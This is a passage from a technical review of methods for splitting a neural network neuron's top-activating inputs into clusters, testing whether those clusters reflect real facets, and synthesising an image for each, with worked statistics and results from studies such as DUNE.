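Another approach starts from the spread within clusters. If $C_1, \dots, C_k$ are the clusters, $n_r$ is the number of points in $C_r$, and $d_{ii'}$ is the squared distance between points $i$ and $i'$, the total spread is

$$W_k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{1}{2 n_r} \sum_{i, i' \in C_r} d_{ii'}$$

$W_k$ is the total squared distance of the points from their own cluster's centre. It tends to fall as $k$ grows, even for data without groups, so minimising it doesn't identify the right $k$. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) mention the statistical folklore that the right $k$ is at the "elbow", where the curve suddenly flattens, but people can disagree about where that is.

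Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, replaced the visual judgement with a comparison. They simulate reference data with no groups, for example points scattered uniformly over the same range, cluster them in the same way, and compute

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

where $E^*$ is the average over the simulated datasets. The rule picks the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ is the standard error of the simulation. The next cluster has to improve the gap by more than simulation noise, and the comparison can begin at $k=1$.

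Suppose several hundred points are spread evenly from 0 to 5. Cutting an evenly filled interval into $k$ equal parts divides $W$ by $k^2$, so two clusters lower $\log W$ by $\log 4 = 1.39$. The reference data are spread the same way, so their $\log W$ falls by about the same amount. The gap therefore does not rise, and the rule stops at one cluster.

Suppose instead that half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the other half between 10 and 12. The average squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre is 25.33 with one cluster and 0.33 with two, a ratio of 76. A third cluster can only split one of the two blocks in half.

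| Data | Step | Fall in $\log W$ | Fall in the reference | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even row | 1 to 2 clusters | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Two blocks | 1 to 2 clusters | 4.33 | 1.39 | +2.94 |
| Two blocks | 2 to 3 clusters | 0.47 | 0.81 | −0.34 |

The rule returns one cluster for the row and two for the blocks.

However, the result depends on the reference. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016), which compares rules for merge trees, a uniform reference often worked better than one aligned with the data's principal components. I expect the opposite for neurons, whose vectors have thousands of correlated entries. Suppose the points are spread evenly along the diagonal of a 100-dimensional box with equal sides. Cutting this line in half divides $W$ by 4, while halving a uniform reference that fills the box lowers $W$ by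 less than 1%. The gap statistic would then find clusters even though the line has none.

 A reference aligned with the principal components avoids this error, because its box is long only where the data are.

The aligned version can still choose too many clusters when the data are curved. The optimised images of a complex cell form a ring, and the matching reference is a filled square. Cutting the ring into two arcs divides $W$ by 1.68, while cutting the square in half divides it by 1.6, so with enough points the rule splits a ring that has no gaps.

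### Agreement between resampled runs

If clusters are real, a second sample from the same source should produce them again. To measure this with Tibshirani and Walther's prediction strength, the researcher splits the data into two halves and clusters each half into $k$ groups. The researcher then groups the second half's points again, using the centres from the first half. For each original cluster in the second half, the researcher calculates the share of its pairs of points that the first half's centres also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares, and the usual choice is the largest $k$ that keeps it above about 0.8. The method can choose $k = 1$, since every pair agrees when there is only one cluster.

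Prediction strength handles the ring correctly, because two samples would cut it at unrelated angles and on average only about two thirds of the pairs would stay together. It can fail on the evenly filled row, which has one best place to cut. Two large samples would both cut the row near the middle and agree almost perfectly on a meaningless division. The gap statistic handles the row correctly but fails on the ring, so it is worth running both.

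When a neuron has only 100 images, halving the data can leave too few images of a small facet for its cluster to reappear reliably. A facet with five images would have two or three in each half.

Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, add randomness to hierarchical clustering and keep the full dataset. At each step, they choose a merge $M$ at random with probability proportional to $\exp(-d(M)/\tau)$, where $d(M)$ is the distance between the two clusters and $\tau$ controls the amount of randomness. Closer pairs are therefore more likely to merge. At each merge they test the hypothesis that all the points in the two clusters share one mean, and they combine the tests into an estimate of the number of clusters, with a limit on the probability of overestimating it. In 100 runs on 30 points from two true clusters, the most common estimate was two.

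In their simulations, clustering with this estimate outperformed standard clustering with the gap statistic. The guarantee only limits overestimation, so the estimate can still be too low and miss a facet. The guarantee also assumes that each point is a mean plus normally distributed noise of equal size in every dimension. Contribution vectors probably violate this assumption because some units vary much more than others, so the limit on overestimation may not hold for them.

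### Density clustering with HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for regions where points are densely packed, and the user doesn't supply $k$. It works in five steps:

1. For each point, find the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. This core distance is small in dense regions.
2. Redefine the distance between two points as the largest of their two core distances and the actual distance between them, which pushes isolated points away from everything.
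3. Build a merge tree from these distances, always joining the groups whose nearest members are closest.
4. Read the tree from the top down. Where a branch divides, count it as a split only if both parts have at least a minimum number of points. Otherwise, the smaller part drops out and the larger part continues as the same cluster.
5. Keep either the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities ("excess of mass") or the smallest ones at the tips of the tree ("leaf").

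Points that drop out of every chosen cluster stay unassigned. This keeps odd images from distorting a cluster's average, whereas k-means assigns every image to a cluster. However, a rare facet can end up among the unassigned points, so it is worth reporting how many there are.

With $m = 1$ and a minimum cluster size of three, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 form two clusters, and the evenly spaced row never splits. With a minimum size of four, neither group of three is large enough to be a cluster, so all six numbers form one cluster. HDBSCAN users therefore choose the smallest group that counts as a cluster instead of choosing $k$.

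By default, the widely used HDBSCAN library will not return just one cluster when using excess-of-mass selection, so it may leave every point unassigned for a neuron with one facet.

### How DUNE's counts depend on its settings

Bağcı and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on HDBSCAN for neurons. Their method, DUNE, uses it to cluster a neuron's contribution vectors and makes one sub-unit per cluster. In the 768-neuron last layer of a DINOv2 model, their example neurons have between one and eight sub-units, but the layer's average was eight, so some neurons must have had more.

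The average changes with two settings: how many of the strongest positions they cluster for each neuron, and the minimum cluster size.

| Model and layer | Positions per neuron | Minimum cluster size | Average sub-units per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B/14, layer 12 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2-B/14, layer 12 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| DINOv2-B/14, layer 12 | 400,000 | 750 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | 100,000 | 250 | 25.7 |
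| Qwen3 0.6B, layer 21 | 100,000 | 250 | 28.1 |

Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 added about 40% more sub-units. Clustering more positions doubled the number of sub-units, since more groups then reached 1,000 members. The larger set also extends far beyond a neuron's peak responses. Its 400,000 positions are nearly a sixth of the roughly 2.6 million that Bağcı and colleagues sampled, taking two from each ImageNet training image.

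Partly to compare DUNE fairly with sparse autoencoders of a given size, the researchers adjusted the number of positions or the minimum cluster size until the total number of sub-units matched. HDBSCAN determined how the sub-units were divided among neurons, but because the total was chosen to match, the average per neuron is weak evidence of how many facets a typical neuron has.

The same caution applies to the number of neurons that clustering split, which was 673 of 768 with 60,000 positions. Clustering also divided three neurons in Gemma 3, a small language model, into 24, 19 and 24 sub-units, and these counts need the same caution. Some of the sub-units have clear subjects, such as copyright notices, sports statistics and words for wailing, but Bağcı and colleagues obtained descriptions for only 18 of the 67, so not all of them are established facets.

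Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means and leaving the rest of DUNE unchanged gave mixed results. One measure, the coherence score, compares the 100 images that most activate a sub-unit. Another, predictability, is how well a single concept predicts the sub-unit's activation on new images.

| Method, about eight sub-units per neuron | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
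| Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Three vision-language models that judged grids of images also preferred HDBSCAN's sub-units. Random division barely helped, so the improvement comes from the clusters and not just from having more units. HDBSCAN varies the number of clusters from neuron to neuron and leaves out ambiguous points. Either could explain why its groups are more coherent, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

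Bağcı and colleagues also varied HDBSCAN's settings, starting from the configuration that averaged four sub-units per neuron:

| Minimum cluster size | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.0 | 35.6 |
| 250 | 58.1 | 34.5 |
| 500 | 61.1 | 30.0 |
| 1,000 | 62.7 | 28.6 |

They describe DUNE as robust to these choices, and every setting did far better than random division, which scored 34.5 for coherence and 12.0 for predictability. But the two measures move in opposite directions. Raising the minimum size $m$ from 1 to 500 increased coherence from 55.1 to 61.9 and lowered predictability from 35.3 to 28.9. Reducing the vectors' dimension with UMAP before clustering gave the highest predictability, 39.2, and the lowest coherence, 54.2. These results therefore don't identify a best minimum size.

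The number of sub-units found for a neuron can differ between runs, even with the same settings and data, because the GPU version of HDBSCAN has small numerical variations. The difference between five and six sub-units may therefore not be meaningful.

Cluster counts from different methods are hard to compare. *NeuronScope* groups written explanations into clusters of at least two. It had only 16 explanations for neuron 8893, so it could have found at most eight clusters. *NeuronScope* found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama, while DUNE found an average of about 26 sub-units per neuron in Gemma, but this difference doesn't show that Gemma's neurons have more facets.

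### A procedure for one neuron

No rule is reliable alone, but a few steps avoid the worst errors:

1. Test one cluster against two before anything else. Use the gap statistic with a reference aligned to the principal components, and check the split with prediction strength. If either favours one cluster, treat the neuron as having one facet, or one continuous range, unless further evidence suggests otherwise.
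2. If the points do divide, build a merge tree or run HDBSCAN at two or more levels of detail. For 100 images, minimum sizes of 5 and 15 would be a sensible start.
3. Report the groups at each level, along with the settings and the number of unassigned points. A division that appears at both levels deserves more confidence than one that appears only at the finer level.
4. Choose the level to present according to the purpose.

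For a quick picture of what a neuron does, the coarse level is usually enough, since three images of green peppers add little to one. Someone searching for a rare or unwanted response should use the fine level and also look through the unassigned points, because an extra group takes only a moment to inspect. To estimate how many neurons in a layer are polysemantic, the researcher should apply one rule to every neuron and report the proportion at several settings. O'Mahony and colleagues' trees make this easy, because the same tree can be used for every threshold.

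## Testing whether the clusters are real

K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whatever the data look like. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions and asked k-means for three clusters. K-means divided the cloud into three regions with clearly different centres. It would also split 100 photographs that all activate a neuron for one reason, and each cluster could yield its own plausible synthetic image.

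Which test to use depends on what it means for a neuron to have "several facets". It could mean that the neuron's inputs form groups, that its response has separate peaks, or that its response has separate upstream causes. Each of these needs different evidence, and a neuron can pass one test and fail another.

### Controls that contain no groups

The most basic control, like the gap statistic, compares the real data with artificial data that have no groups. Given $n$ vectors $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, a researcher can make each artificial point by

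$$x^* = \bar{x} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

where the $g_i$ are fresh random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The artificial points have the same spread in every direction as the real ones, and the same correlations between units, but they form a single cloud. The researcher clusters them with the same settings, scores the result, and repeats this a hundred times or so. If the artificial clusters often score as well as the real ones, the score is no evidence of facets.

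The result depends on the shape of the artificial data. Cutting a bell curve in the middle leaves 36% of its variance inside the two halves. Two tight groups leave almost none, so they easily pass a test against bell-shaped data. Points spread evenly along a line leave 25%, so with enough points they would pass too, although there is no gap between the halves. Comparing against uniform data, as the gap statistic does, rules out this false split, so it is worth requiring a division to beat both kinds of artificial data.

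Such controls matter most for scores computed by always splitting the images into two groups. One example is Bağcı and colleagues' Polysemanticity score, which equals one minus the similarity between the two groups' centres. No value of this score corresponds to finding a single cluster.

Suppose a unit's embeddings are spread evenly over a 60° fan. K-means cuts the fan in half, the centres lie 30° apart, and the score is $1 - \cos 30° = 13\%$. Two tight groups 25° apart score 9%, so the unit with one continuous range looks more polysemantic than the unit with two facets. In the last layer of DINOv2, the original neurons averaged 23.5% and DUNE's sub-units 15.1%. The drop suggests that each sub-unit's images are more alike, but an average of 15.1% isn't enough to tell whether a typical sub-unit still has two facets.

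Gupta and Kumar compare each of the three parts of their index with a distribution that assumes no structure. The parts measure how well a neuron's patches separate in CLIP's space, how the groups relate to class labels, and how they relate to concepts expressed in words. The index multiplies the three, so a neuron needs a high value on all of them to score high. But the first comparison uses rotated data, so it can't show whether clusters arose by chance. The other two parts could both be high for a neuron that detects one abstract pattern in many kinds of object.

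Bağcı and colleagues ran a different kind of control, randomly splitting each neuron's incoming weights into groups without using the contribution vectors. They showed that the number of sub-units alone does not explain why DUNE's are more coherent.

Beating the random split shows that the contribution vectors carry information about the images, but it does not show that the neuron has eight facets or where the boundaries between clusters lie. If a neuron responds to one continuous range, cutting the range in two still gives each half more uniform images than a random division of the weights would.

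### Maps that exaggerate groups

Studies often support their clusters with a two-dimensional map. Dreyer and colleagues drew a UMAP map of a neuron's contribution vectors to check that distinct clusters existed before running k-means with two groups. Nguyen and colleagues relied on a map more heavily, running k-means on the t-SNE positions themselves.

t-SNE can produce clumps from data that barely have any. It first converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For point $i$, the probability of choosing point $j$ is

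$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. t-SNE sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Suppose the squared distance is 100 between any two points in the same half of the data and 101 between points in different halves. Subtracting 99 from every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so 100 and 101 give the same probabilities as 1 and 2. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to the scale, they also give the same probabilities as 100 and 200. A difference of 1% and a doubling therefore lead to the same map.

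*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes a plot that shows two obvious clusters, although the original points are nearly equidistant. In a second example, the data divide easily into two clusters apart from one deliberately placed point, but the plot shows a shapeless blob. The paper also proves that t-SNE can't place one point far away from all the others, whatever the input. A stray image in a top-activating set may therefore look like an ordinary member of a group in the plot.

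t-SNE can also hide strong clusters, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives examples from real data. Changing the settings didn't solve the problem, because a map that scores better on t-SNE's objective can display the clusters worse.

The proofs concern t-SNE, but UMAP has a similar weakness. For each point, UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from all the point's distances and rescales the results before linking the points, so adding a constant to every distance doesn't change the links. Clumps on either map are a reason to look more closely at the original vectors. Mapping artificial data drawn from a single cloud, with the same settings, shows how much clumping the method produces by itself.

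### Significance tests that allow for the clustering

A test of whether two clusters have different averages usually gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true difference. Ordinary tests fail here. Suppose 100 points from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 are cut at the middle. The halves have averages of about −0.8 and 0.8, and the standard error of the difference between two groups of 50 is 0.2. The difference is eight standard errors, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of about $10^{-15}$, even though all the points came from the same bell curve.

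Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, attribute the error to using the data twice, once to choose the groups and once to compare them. They also show that splitting the data does not fix it. They clustered one half, assigned each point in the second half to a cluster using its three nearest neighbours in the first, and then tested only the second half. The test still found differences far too often, because it compared the same positions that had been used to assign the points. In the bell-curve example, every new point left of the cut joins the left cluster, so the two groups' means again differ by 1.6 standard deviations.

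The test that Gao and colleagues propose compares the observed difference only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters:

1. Cluster the points and measure the distance $d$ between the centres of two clusters.
2. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line joining their centres, keep everything else fixed, and find the set $S$ of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
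3. Calculate the probability of a distance of at least $d$ if the true averages were equal, counting only the distances in $S$.

In symbols,

$$p = P\big(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S\big), \qquad \phi \sim \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_1} + \tfrac{1}{n_2}}\;\chi_q$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the cluster sizes, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $q$ is the number of dimensions, and $\chi_q$ is the distribution of the length of a vector of $q$ standard normal numbers.

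Chen and Witten adapted the test to k-means by requiring the same assignments at every step of the algorithm. In one of their simulations, which contained real groups, two clusters lay 4.37 apart and k-means returned the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. With $\sigma = 1$, two dimensions and ten points in each cluster, the p-value is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{4.37^2 - 3.59^2}{2 \times 0.2}\Big) \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

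against about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ for the ordinary test. Both detect the difference. The two tests disagree when the clusters exist only because the algorithm cut there. If the distance were 1.7 and the lower limit 1.6, the ordinary test would give 0.0007 and the selective one 0.44.

A neuron with five clusters has ten pairs to compare. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to several pairs. Screening a whole layer requires many more tests. If 2,048 neurons each had only one facet, about 100 would appear to have two clusters by chance at the usual 5% level, so the threshold should be much stricter.

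Like the merge-tree method of Wu and colleagues, the test assumes noise of equal size in every dimension. It also assumes independent points, but several positions from one photograph aren't independent. Nor does it test for a gap between the clusters. The model gives each point its own true average, and the hypothesis under test is that the two clusters' averages are equal. If a neuron responds to a continuous range of images, the two ends of the range truly differ, so the test can correctly reject the hypothesis even though there are no separate groups.

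The test does not identify what separates two clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes it as suitable for checking clusters, since it compares whole cluster centres, but not for finding which individual measurements differ. A researcher who wants to name the upstream units that distinguish two facets needs to find those individual differences, and ordinary tests on each unit would repeat the original mistake of testing clusters on the data used to form them.

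### Held-out images and repeated runs

Held-out images can reveal a gap between two clusters if the researcher doesn't sort them into clusters first. The researcher can look for the gap along the line between the cluster centres, but the images that defined the clusters are misleading there. For example, if 100 vectors of pure noise with 2,000 entries each are divided at random into two groups of 50, the groups lie about nine standard deviations apart along the line between their centres, because each vector helped to determine its own group's centre. New noise vectors form a single hump along the same line.

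The researcher should therefore find the line using half of the images, project the other half onto it without using labels, and look for two humps with a dip between them. A ring of responses, like that of a complex cell, also gives two humps, because more of its points fall near the ends of the line than near the middle. However, a ring would also give two humps along a second line at right angles to the first, while two compact clusters would not.

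DUNE's clusters can also be tested on new images, because each sub-unit computes an activation for any image. Bağcı and colleagues found the clusters using ImageNet's training images and measured coherence on its evaluation images. The coherence of 64.9 on images not used for clustering is good evidence that the groups are not specific to one sample.

They also ran DUNE three times and compared the sub-units. For each neuron, they matched the sub-units from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and lowered the score if the runs had produced different numbers of sub-units. For example, a neuron with five sub-units in one run and six in the other would score about 0.73 if the matched pairs were 0.90 similar. The average score over neurons and pairs of runs was 91.66%, compared with 86.85% for the most stable of the sparse autoencoders tested. A sparse autoencoder is a separately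 trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many.

All three DUNE runs used the same data. DUNE also has no random starting point, so its runs varied only because of small numerical differences in the clustering software. The autoencoders started from different random weights each time. The 91.66% means that DUNE's result is largely reproducible on the same images. Drawing a new sample of images for each run would test whether the same facets reappear, and would probably give a lower figure.

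Perfect stability would not show that the clusters are real. PCA scored 100% in the same comparison because it always returns the same directions for the same data, but its units had a coherence of about 33, lower than that of the original neurons.

### A second dataset and a second measure of similarity

Two groups of photographs may look separate only because the dataset lacks the images that would fall between them. If a collection shows peppers growing on plants and peppers on chopping boards but none in baskets or shopping bags, a neuron that responds to every pepper will have two well-separated groups. New photographs from the same collection will still leave out the intermediate cases, but a dataset from another source may include them. A second dataset is most useful if it does, because groups that reappear in a similar dataset could be separate due to the same omission.

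Image classes can also create gaps between clusters. In ResNet-50, a heavily represented class, such as custard apples, sometimes formed its own cluster. Removing that class and clustering again shows whether the remaining images still divide into groups.

A second measure of similarity protects against a different error, in which the score is biased towards whatever the clustering optimised. Bağcı and colleagues compared ways to build sub-units, including two that cluster a layer's activations and use each cluster's centre as a new direction. The coherence score compares images in the same activation space, which gives these two an advantage.

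| Sub-units from | Coherence | Predictability | Rank given by vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Contribution vectors, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |
| Contribution vectors, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Random split | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |

The activation-based variants have by far the highest coherence. But the three vision-language models ranked the k-means version below the random split, so a researcher who had used only the coherence score would have chosen the wrong method.

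Two measures of similarity can produce nearly the same clusters even when no gap separates them. For example, if a neuron responds to dogs of every size, both measures may split the range near the middle. Agreement between the measures is therefore most convincing when the held-out images also show a dip between the clusters.

### Varied images with one shared property

Two measures can also both be wrong if they describe an image's content and the neuron responds to something else. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes a clear example from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The dataset images that most activated feature 9984 shared no object or texture, only a composition running along the same diagonal.

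The images the study optimised for this feature showed thin coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right, at several stages of the generation process and from several random seeds. Clustering the dataset images by content would have sorted them into groups of objects or scenes, and each group would have looked like a facet. The groups would probably have passed tests on held-out images and with a second content-based model, because the images do differ in content.

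The evidence for the diagonal is good but not conclusive. The optimised images reached activations of 7 to 10.6, well above the normal maximum of 3 to 4. Each optimisation also started from an image that the researchers had generated by amplifying the same feature, which may have supplied some of the strokes. A simple test would be to mirror the dataset images, which keeps the objects but reverses the diagonal. The activation should fall if the feature detects the diagonal and stay about the same if it detects the objects.

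The 2016 study's unit 22, whose images shared a goggle-like outline, may be a similar case. The same problem can arise in language models with words that have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines GPT-2 neurons that respond to a particular word form, which polysemanticity measures tend to flag. Of these neurons, 67.3% did not distinguish the word's senses, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. Clustering such a neuron's inputs by meaning might separate river banks from savings banks, even though the neuron responds only to the word "bank".

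### Checking each cluster's description on generated images

A description of a cluster makes a prediction that new images can test. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate those images. Their method works on the second-to-last layer of an image classifier:

1. Keep the neurons whose activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times their median activation, which removes neurons without a clear preference.
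2. Take each neuron's 20 strongest images, crop them to the region that activates it most, and cluster the crops with a merge tree, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.
3. Use CLIP to choose the two concepts from a fixed list that best match each cluster.
4. Generate pictures of each concept with a text-to-image model.
5. Calculate the activation rate, the share of the generated pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary dataset images do.

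For neuron 162 of ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, clustering led to the hypotheses "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the coats and 0.26 for the beards, so the neuron probably detects curly fur. Beards may have been included because they look similar.

Ji and colleagues then average the activation rates over all hypotheses, discard the hypotheses below that average, and average the rest. In ResNet-50 this gave 86.3%, against 57.9% for the best earlier method. Discarding the weakest hypotheses necessarily raises the average, so it is fairer to compare the earlier method with the 72.9% that their method reached without the verification step. With verification but without clustering, the figure was 81.5%, so clustering helped, but less than verification did.

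The cut-off may also remove real facets. Ordinary dataset images activate the neuron above its threshold 1% of the time, so the beards' rate of 26% is far above chance. The beards may be a weaker facet, or they may be images that share some of the fur's texture. Reporting the rate for every hypothesis, including the discarded ones, would let readers judge these cases.

The check detects descriptions that are too broad more easily than ones that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) contrasts calling a neuron "animals" when it responds only to dogs with calling it "black cat" when it responds to all cats. Generated pictures of other animals would expose the first mistake, but pictures of black cats wouldn't expose the second, because they would all activate the neuron. If clustering had divided that neuron's images into black, white and ginger cats, all three descriptions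 would pass. Passing the check therefore supports a description but doesn't show that the clusters are separate facets. Using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters makes such false splits more likely, because the score is undefined for a single cluster.

Generated images also have to resemble the network's training images. The activation rate was 75.5% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, so a low rate in such a domain may be due to poor generated images rather than a wrong hypothesis.

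### Activation along a path between two clusters

A neuron's response may have a single peak even when the photographs that activate it form separate clusters. To look for separate peaks, a researcher chooses a strongly activating image from each of two clusters, makes a series of images that leads from one to the other, and records the activation along the way. If the activation stays high throughout, that counts strongly against separate peaks. A drop partway supports them, but it may only mean that the path went through bad images.

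For a complex cell, following a straight path between two preferred images can wrongly suggest that they belong to separate clusters. The cell's preferred images form a single ring, but blending two striped images whose light and dark bands are swapped gives uniform grey at the midpoint, where the activation drops sharply. Sliding the stripes gradually from one position to the other keeps the activation high throughout.

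Vrabel and colleagues got around such barriers in class predictions by optimising the worst point of the blend. The same approach works for a single neuron:

1. Measure the activation along the straight blend and find its lowest point.
2. Optimise the image at that point to raise the activation, with a penalty that keeps it natural-looking.
3. Measure the activation along the two new straight segments, and repeat if a valley remains.
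4. Do the same for pairs of images from within one cluster.

The baseline from step 4 is needed because blends of two photographs look like double exposures, so activation often drops even when both show the same thing. If activation falls to 65% between clusters and to 70% within them, the drop between clusters is weak evidence of separate facets. If it falls to 20% between clusters and 70% within them, even after several rounds of optimisation, the clusters probably contain separate peaks. The result still depends on the penalty, since allowing less natural images makes more paths between the clusters possible.

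### Removing one cluster's upstream units

If two facets have separate causes, removing the units that drive one should leave the other largely intact. To test this, the researcher averages the contribution vectors in each cluster and sets to zero the previous-layer units that contribute much more to cluster A than to cluster B. The researcher then measures how far the neuron's activation falls on each cluster's images.

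Suppose one upstream unit contributes 6 to the neuron's activation on cluster A's images and 0 on cluster B's, and a second unit does the reverse. Removing the first unit reduces the activation from 6 to 0 on A and leaves it at 6 on B, so the clusters have separate causes. If the first unit instead contributes 4 on A and 2 on B, and the second contributes 2 on A and 4 on B, removing the first reduces the activation from 6 to 2 on A and from 6 to 4 on B. In that case both clusters depend on both units, in different proportions.

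Removing the units that contributed most to cluster A is a circular test if the clusters came from contribution vectors and the researcher measures the same images. The neuron adds up its contributions, so A's responses are bound to fall. The test becomes informative when run on new photographs of each supposed facet, chosen by subject rather than by contribution vector. Removing random units with a similar total contribution provides a control. Removing units further upstream, where the effect is no longer a simple subtraction, would be a stronger test.

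*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports a related experiment on word senses in GPT-2, but it measured the model's predictions instead of one neuron's activation. For 53 words with two senses, the study switched off 142 neurons at a time and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text less well.

| Neurons switched off | Change in perplexity, sense A | Change in perplexity, sense B |
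|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Not selective | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the sense-B neurons clearly damaged one sense and barely affected the other. The evidence for sense A is much weaker, because removing random neurons changed its perplexity by a similar amount in the opposite direction. The two results would have looked equally convincing without this random control.

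Bağcı and colleagues intervened on sub-units in a model that writes captions for images. At one setting, zeroing the sub-units most responsible for recognising an object removed that object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects mentioned. The same intervention on whole neurons removed the object from only 15% of captions and kept 79% of the others. Sub-units therefore give more control over which objects the model's captions mention, but this evidence concerns their downstream effects and doesn't establish that each one has its own upstream cause.

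The table lists the main tests in the order of the three meanings of "several facets", starting with groups among the inputs.

| Test | What it can show | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with no groups | The division is better than the algorithm would make in a single cloud | Artificial clusters score as well as the real ones |
| Selective significance test | Two cluster averages differ by more than the clustering itself would cause | A large p-value, even if an ordinary test gives a tiny one |
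| Random split of the neuron's weights | The improvement doesn't come from having more units | Random sub-units are as coherent as the clustered ones |
| Held-out images, unlabelled | A gap exists in images that didn't define the clusters | One hump along the line between the centres |
| Repeated runs on new samples | The same groups reappear | Groups move, merge or vanish |
| Second dataset | The gap isn't an omission from the first dataset | New images fill the space between the groups |
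| Second similarity measure | The groups don't depend on one description of the images | The groups mix, or a score falls sharply |
| Generated images of each description | The neuron responds to the described concept | Few generated images activate the neuron strongly |
| Activation along a path | The clusters lie on separate peaks | A plateau, or a valley no deeper than those within a cluster |
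| Removal of upstream units | The clusters have separate causes | Both clusters' responses fall, or random removal has the same effect |

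## Synthesising one image per cluster and checking the result

A researcher makes an image for a cluster of photographs by optimising it to increase a chosen objective. If the objective ties the image only loosely to the cluster, the original neuron remains the target, but the optimisation may produce the wrong facet. Objectives that tie it more closely produce the intended facet more reliably, partly because they replace the neuron with a different target.

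### A starting image or a penalty

The 2016 method of Nguyen and colleagues uses a cluster only to choose the starting image, and some of its runs then drifted to another facet. A penalty for leaving the cluster acts at every step. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations that image $x$ produces in some layer, $\mu_c$ is a target list for cluster $c$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

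$$\max_x\; a(x) - R(x) - \beta\,\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement from a penalty of this kind. One likely difficulty is that the target reflects everything in the photographs, including parts that don't affect the neuron. The target may also match no real image. Suppose $\mu_c$ is the cluster's average, half of its pepper photographs include a chopping board, and one unit has an activation of 10 with a board and 0 without. The average is 5, so the penalty for that unit is $25\beta$ whether the image has a clear board or none, and it is lowest for an image with half a board. Lowering $\beta$ weakens this effect but lets the image drift again.

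### Steering towards a named facet

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger method, faceted feature visualization, for the image half of CLIP, where many neurons respond to one subject in very different forms. One neuron responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable.

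Their method has three steps:

1. Collect images of a theme, such as faces.
2. Train a linear probe on a lower layer's activations. The probe has one weight per unit, and its weighted sum separates the theme's images from generic natural images.
3. Synthesise an image that maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g$ maps the image to the lower layer's activations, $f$ maps those to the neuron's activation, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The first term is ordinary activation maximisation. In the second, $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ multiplies each unit's activation by its gradient, which gives the image's contribution vector at that layer. The second term is therefore larger when the image activates the neuron through units that are typical of the theme.

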